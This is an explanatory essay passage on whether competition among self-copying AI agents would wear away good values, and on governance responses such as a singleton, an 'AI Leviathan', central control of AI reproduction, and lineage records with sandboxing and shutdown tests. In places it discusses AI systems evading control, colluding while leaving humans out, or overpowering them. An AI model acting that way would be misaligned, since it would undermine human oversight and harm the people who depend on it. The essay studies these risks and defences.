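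An agreement works only if every party dislikes the race. A lasting handicap on good values would be harder to remove, but according to one well-known argument, there is no such handicap. *The strategy-stealing assumption*, a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, starts from a world in which humans control 99% of resources and an AI system with other aims controls 1%. If humans split into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI system, there are 100 equal competitors. By symmetry, each can expect the same share of the future, so humans can expect 99% of it. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor.

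The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any move and then use that strategy too. Both would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

When applied to values, the idea relies on instrumental convergence. An agent that wants to fill the universe with happy people can build the same factories, weapons and ships as one that wants to fill it with paperclips. They behave differently only at the end, when they use the resources they have gathered.

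People do not save everything for the distant future. If humans spent half of their 99% of resources on themselves now and the AI system saved its whole 1%, humans would hold 98% of what remained. If they spent nine tenths, they would hold 91%. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss, after which the two compete on equal terms. A difference in growth rates would be much worse. If the AI system's resources grew just 0.1 percentage points a year faster, the human share would fall from 99% to 1% in a little over 9,000 years.

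A critic of the essay pointed out that people make mistakes that an AI system with its own goals would not make. If a human's AI system accepts those mistakes, or avoids any plan its owner cannot understand, it cannot copy a rival's best strategy. Christiano replied that he meant an AI system that serves what its owner would want on reflection, such as keeping control of flexible resources. This answers the objection in principle, but the essay's assumption then depends on building such a system.

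Carlsmith lists other ways good values could be a handicap. Agents may be constrained by a refusal to lie or steal. Those that want to protect human bodies have to defend them against diseases that cannot harm machines. Careful agents may also lose time thinking about whether their plans are right, while careless ones go ahead and never discover their mistakes.

### Agents that want only to grow

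An agent that valued only growth would break the assumption most directly. Carlsmith imagines one that reaches a new galaxy and burns nearly all of it to get to the next galaxy 1% faster. An agent that wanted paperclips would never do this, because it could match that speed only by burning matter it wanted to turn into paperclips.

A 1% advantage in speed could matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on whether the competitors are after the same resources. Suppose two fleets head for the same distant galaxies and the slower one takes a billion years to reach them. The faster one arrives about 10 million years earlier, and if the first to arrive keeps a galaxy, the faster fleet gets them all. If the fleets set out in opposite directions, each keeps its own half of the sky, and the faster one reaches only about 3% more volume in the same time.

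Burning galaxies for fuel might not add much speed either. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argue that a single solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every galaxy within reach. If so, colonists would not need to refuel at each galaxy on the way, and the growth-only agent could gain extra speed only by using more resources at the start.

How much an agent can devote to values other than growth depends on whether defence is easier than attack. If an agent can defend a galaxy with 1% of its resources, it can use the other 99% to support happy lives, even next to a hostile neighbour. If defence takes 90%, only 10% is left for those lives. If no defence works, the agent loses the galaxy. An arms race with a rival that values only growth is also hard to end by agreement, because the rival doesn't regret the resources it puts into weapons.

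One reader of Carlsmith's talk thought defenders were about 80% likely to have the advantage, since attackers in space have to use a lot of resources to cross huge distances. The reader therefore estimated that unrestricted competition with agents that value only growth would lose roughly 20% of the future's value. But the reader added that the most efficient structures in space might be too large to dodge an attack. These figures are little more than intuition, since nobody has any experience of interstellar war.

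As a historical example of strong defence, Assadi notes that farmers displaced hunter-gatherers from most good farmland but for thousands of years could not reach some remote islands, such as the Andamans in the Indian Ocean. The islanders could live as they liked until sailors learned to cross the ocean. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will leave groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing can travel between them, which would protect their inhabitants far better than the sea protected the islanders. Agents with good values could therefore compete hard until they were safe and enjoy life afterwards, provided they were willing to wait and their values did not change.

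It is also uncertain whether agents that value only growth would ever appear. Carlsmith warns that they could emerge gradually, as agents that seek money or power for other reasons come to value it for its own sake. A company founded to cure diseases might at first want profits to pay for research, and later choose its research by profit alone. At each step, the agents that care more about growth have a slight advantage.

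### Whether agents could preserve their values

Competition can change a population's values only if values vary. Human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Assadi points out that AI systems need not age, that they could store their values with error correction, and that people could reset a system whose goals had drifted. Goals that some group of humans chose at the start might then last indefinitely.

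Copying values accurately matters more as generations add up. If each successor has a 99.9% chance of keeping its predecessor's values, a line of 1,000 generations has a 37% chance of never losing them. If each successor's chance is 99.9999%, the line's chance rises to 99.9%.

But checking successors takes time, and agents that do not care what their successors value can skip it. Suppose two lineages start at the same size, and the careless one doubles every 10 days while the careful one takes 11 because it spends a day on checks. The careless lineage would be twice as large as the careful one after 110 days, and about 1,000 times as large after three years. Competition would then keep shaping values, by favouring agents that worry less about changes in them. This pressure is probably strongest at a frontier, where agents that expand faster can claim more resources. Once agents have claimed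 everything, the careless have less to gain from speed, and checks may also have become quicker.

Bostrom also points out that preservation stops new growth-only agents from arising by accident but does nothing about those that already exist. Some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure if they could, and perfect copying would preserve their values too. Accurate copying also does not prevent an agent from changing as it learns or acquires new abilities. A society that ruled out all such change would have to ban most experiments and personal growth, which Bostrom thinks would be a bad outcome.

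### Whether competition could produce good values

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued more hopefully in December 2025 that human values themselves came from competition. People who cooperated beat people who fought alone, and kindness, fairness and anger at cheats helped them cooperate. A society of competing AI systems might need similar values and evolve them again.

Competition does not always leave only one type either. A great many species of plankton coexist, even though they compete fiercely in an ocean that looks much the same everywhere. Millidge's explanation is that when one species becomes very common, others benefit from specialising against it. AI systems could likewise band together against one that was taking over, unless it was stronger than all the rest combined.

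Millidge thinks moral rules are shortcuts for agents that cannot work out the best move every time. Suppose theft would bring a gain of 50 in 1 case out of 1,000. An agent that checks every case gains 0.05 per case on average, before subtracting the effort of checking. If each check reduces its gain by 1, the agent does better to follow the rule "never steal", but if the reduction is only 0.01, it does better to keep checking. Millidge admits that very intelligent AI systems might therefore cooperate without having moral values, because they could keep calculating when betrayal would benefit them.

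His critics think this is the likely result. Two agents that cooperate because it benefits them will stop when it no longer does, whereas friends care about each other even when they gain nothing by it. Companies already keep contracts and protect their reputations, but most of us would see no value in a world of only companies, with no people in them. AI systems that trusted one another would also have no particular reason to include humans.

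Competition may well preserve cooperation, but it is much less certain to preserve anything else people value. Carlsmith thinks consciousness may come with any mind that can think about itself. If so, a world of agents that value only growth would be full of experience, though not necessarily pleasant experience. He compares such a world to nature, which has both beauty and a lot of suffering.

### Whether anyone will choose the future

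Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Farming is his main historical example. It fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers tended to win fights with hunter-gatherers over land. Yet early farmers were worse nourished and had more diseases. Most people would probably not have chosen this change, but nobody in the Stone Age could have organised a worldwide choice.

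Competition seems weaker today. Many countries, for example, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably cost them money. Assadi suspects that this freedom to make costly choices is temporary. Technology now changes too quickly for selection to spread the institutions best suited to it. If technological progress eventually stops, those institutions could spread. Population growth could also bring incomes back down to subsistence, leaving people little to spend on anything except survival.

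He sees three ways to avoid an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defence. If the future will be evolutionary whenever all three are missing, then:

chance of an evolutionary future ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence)

The second and third probabilities are conditional on the earlier solutions having failed. Someone who gives each of the three solutions a 50% chance of failing gets a 12.5% chance of an evolutionary future. To get below 1%, they would have to give each about a 20% chance of failing. These results are minimums, because a world government could exist and still fail to control competition. They are also conditional on humanity first avoiding extinction and a takeover by AI. Assadi leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be bad. Farming, for example, made life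 worse for many early farmers, but their descendants later benefited from modern medicine.

### A single power over everyone

Bostrom proposes changing which agents are fittest. Suppose there are two equally wealthy groups of uploads, and those that outsource their minds grow richer by 5% a year while those that keep whole minds grow richer by 4%. A yearly tax of 0.5% of the outsourcers' wealth, paid to the whole minds, would make both groups grow by 4.5%. The outsourcers would keep doing useful work without taking over.

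He doubts that people would protect whole minds voluntarily. Even if a million people wanted such minds to exist in the distant future, each would know that their contribution made almost no difference, so they might spend the money on something else. A single state could impose the tax, but selection among states would favour rivals that let the outsourcers take over.

Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution in the long run. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a lasting alliance or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. A singleton would block premise 5 because it would have no rival to take advantage of its slower growth. To keep control over distant colonies, it could wait to settle space until it could build colonists that wanted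 to obey its basic laws and would pass that wish on.

The tax reduces growth somewhat, but the greater drawback is the danger of concentrating so much power. Bostrom acknowledges that an oppressive singleton could become global and permanent. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a worldwide totalitarian state could be unusually stable because its people would have no freer country to compare it with and its economy could stagnate without falling behind other countries.

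A singleton could also collapse. Even if it lasted a million years, that would be only a small part of the time the Earth can support life, and competition would start again afterwards. Hanson suspects that a government without competitors would slowly decay, as old companies and legal systems do. A singleton that had restrained its own growth might also lose to an alien civilisation that had not, if they met.

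### AI systems that restrain one another

Hendrycks proposes using AI systems as part of the restraint. Under goal subordination, each agent does a narrow task that serves a larger aim, as employees do in a company. This weakens premise 3 for individual agents, because an agent that owns nothing and has no influence over its own copying gains little from being greedy. Dividing the work makes it slower, since somebody has to check and combine the results. Organisations also remain free to compete with each other, so selection could still favour the greediest ones.

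His "AI Leviathan", named after Thomas Hobbes's term for a state strong enough to keep the peace, would be a group of cooperative AI systems powerful enough to control any that broke the rules. Like a singleton, it would block premise 5, but it would have to stay ahead of those it policed. If it started with 90% of all power and grew by 9.5% a year because policing uses resources, while the outsiders grew by 10%, they would catch up after about 480 years. It would therefore have to use its early lead to limit their growth. People would also need some way to control the Leviathan, since AI systems that could defeat every rival could probably defeat humans too.

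### Control over AI reproduction

Müller and colleagues want to keep the reproduction of evolvable AI under central human control. This would block the uncontrolled form of premise 3.

Central control of copying would burden anyone who now uses open-weight models. A person who has downloaded such a model can copy it without permission, so effective control would probably require restrictions on publishing new ones. Small companies and independent researchers would lose most, while whoever granted permission to copy would gain power over the whole industry. People would still choose which systems to copy, and they might keep choosing resource-hungry ones because they were profitable. Even nearly complete control would favour any systems that could evade it.

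Müller and colleagues accept such drawbacks because they argue that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, people should act on the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry's complaint that the precautionary principle ignores the benefits people give up is partly right here. If strict control delayed a useful medical system by five years, some patients would die waiting. A more basic problem is that control has its own worst case, since a power that decided which AI systems could exist might become the permanent tyranny that Bostrom and Caplan describe. Precaution is therefore a better argument for narrow, easily reversed measures than for creating such a power.

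### Limits that regulators could measure

Rana and Singh make a narrower proposal. They point out that current rules mostly examine what a single AI system is for and what it can do, so regulators could miss the moment when many changing copies become an evolving population. They cite Continual Harness, a recent project in which an AI agent improves its own prompt, memory, skills and helper agents during one continuous run.

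They would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records, something like a pedigree for software. The records would show where each version got its prompts, memories, tools and added training. Developers could release an agent only if it met fixed conditions:

- It cannot obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision.
- It runs in a sandbox, and an independent system logs its high-risk actions.
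- Each variant carries a signature that its developer can revoke.
- It has passed shutdown tests under conditions different from those of its training.

The records alone would not block any premise, but they would help regulators see when premise 3 was becoming true in its uncontrolled form, and the limits on deployment would then help prevent that. The limit on cloud computing would also weaken premise 4, because an agent that cannot obtain computers for itself cannot take them from people that way.

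These rules would be far less burdensome than a world government, and regulators could relax any that proved unnecessary. But they would still take a lot of work. If 10,000 customers each had an agent that rewrote its prompt 20 times a day, the developer would have to record 200,000 new versions daily. No person could read them all, so other AI systems would do most of the checking and might miss the same faults. Rana and Singh do not say how much self-modification is too much, and regulators who set the limit too high could allow an evolving population.

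The rules would not bind developers in countries that had not adopted them, and criminals anywhere could ignore them. An agreement among the main AI powers could cover some of these developers without a singleton, if each power could check on the others. The fishers of Alanya could check on each other because everyone knew whose turn it was at each spot. States could monitor large data centres in a similar way, but a model copied onto a few drives is much harder to detect.
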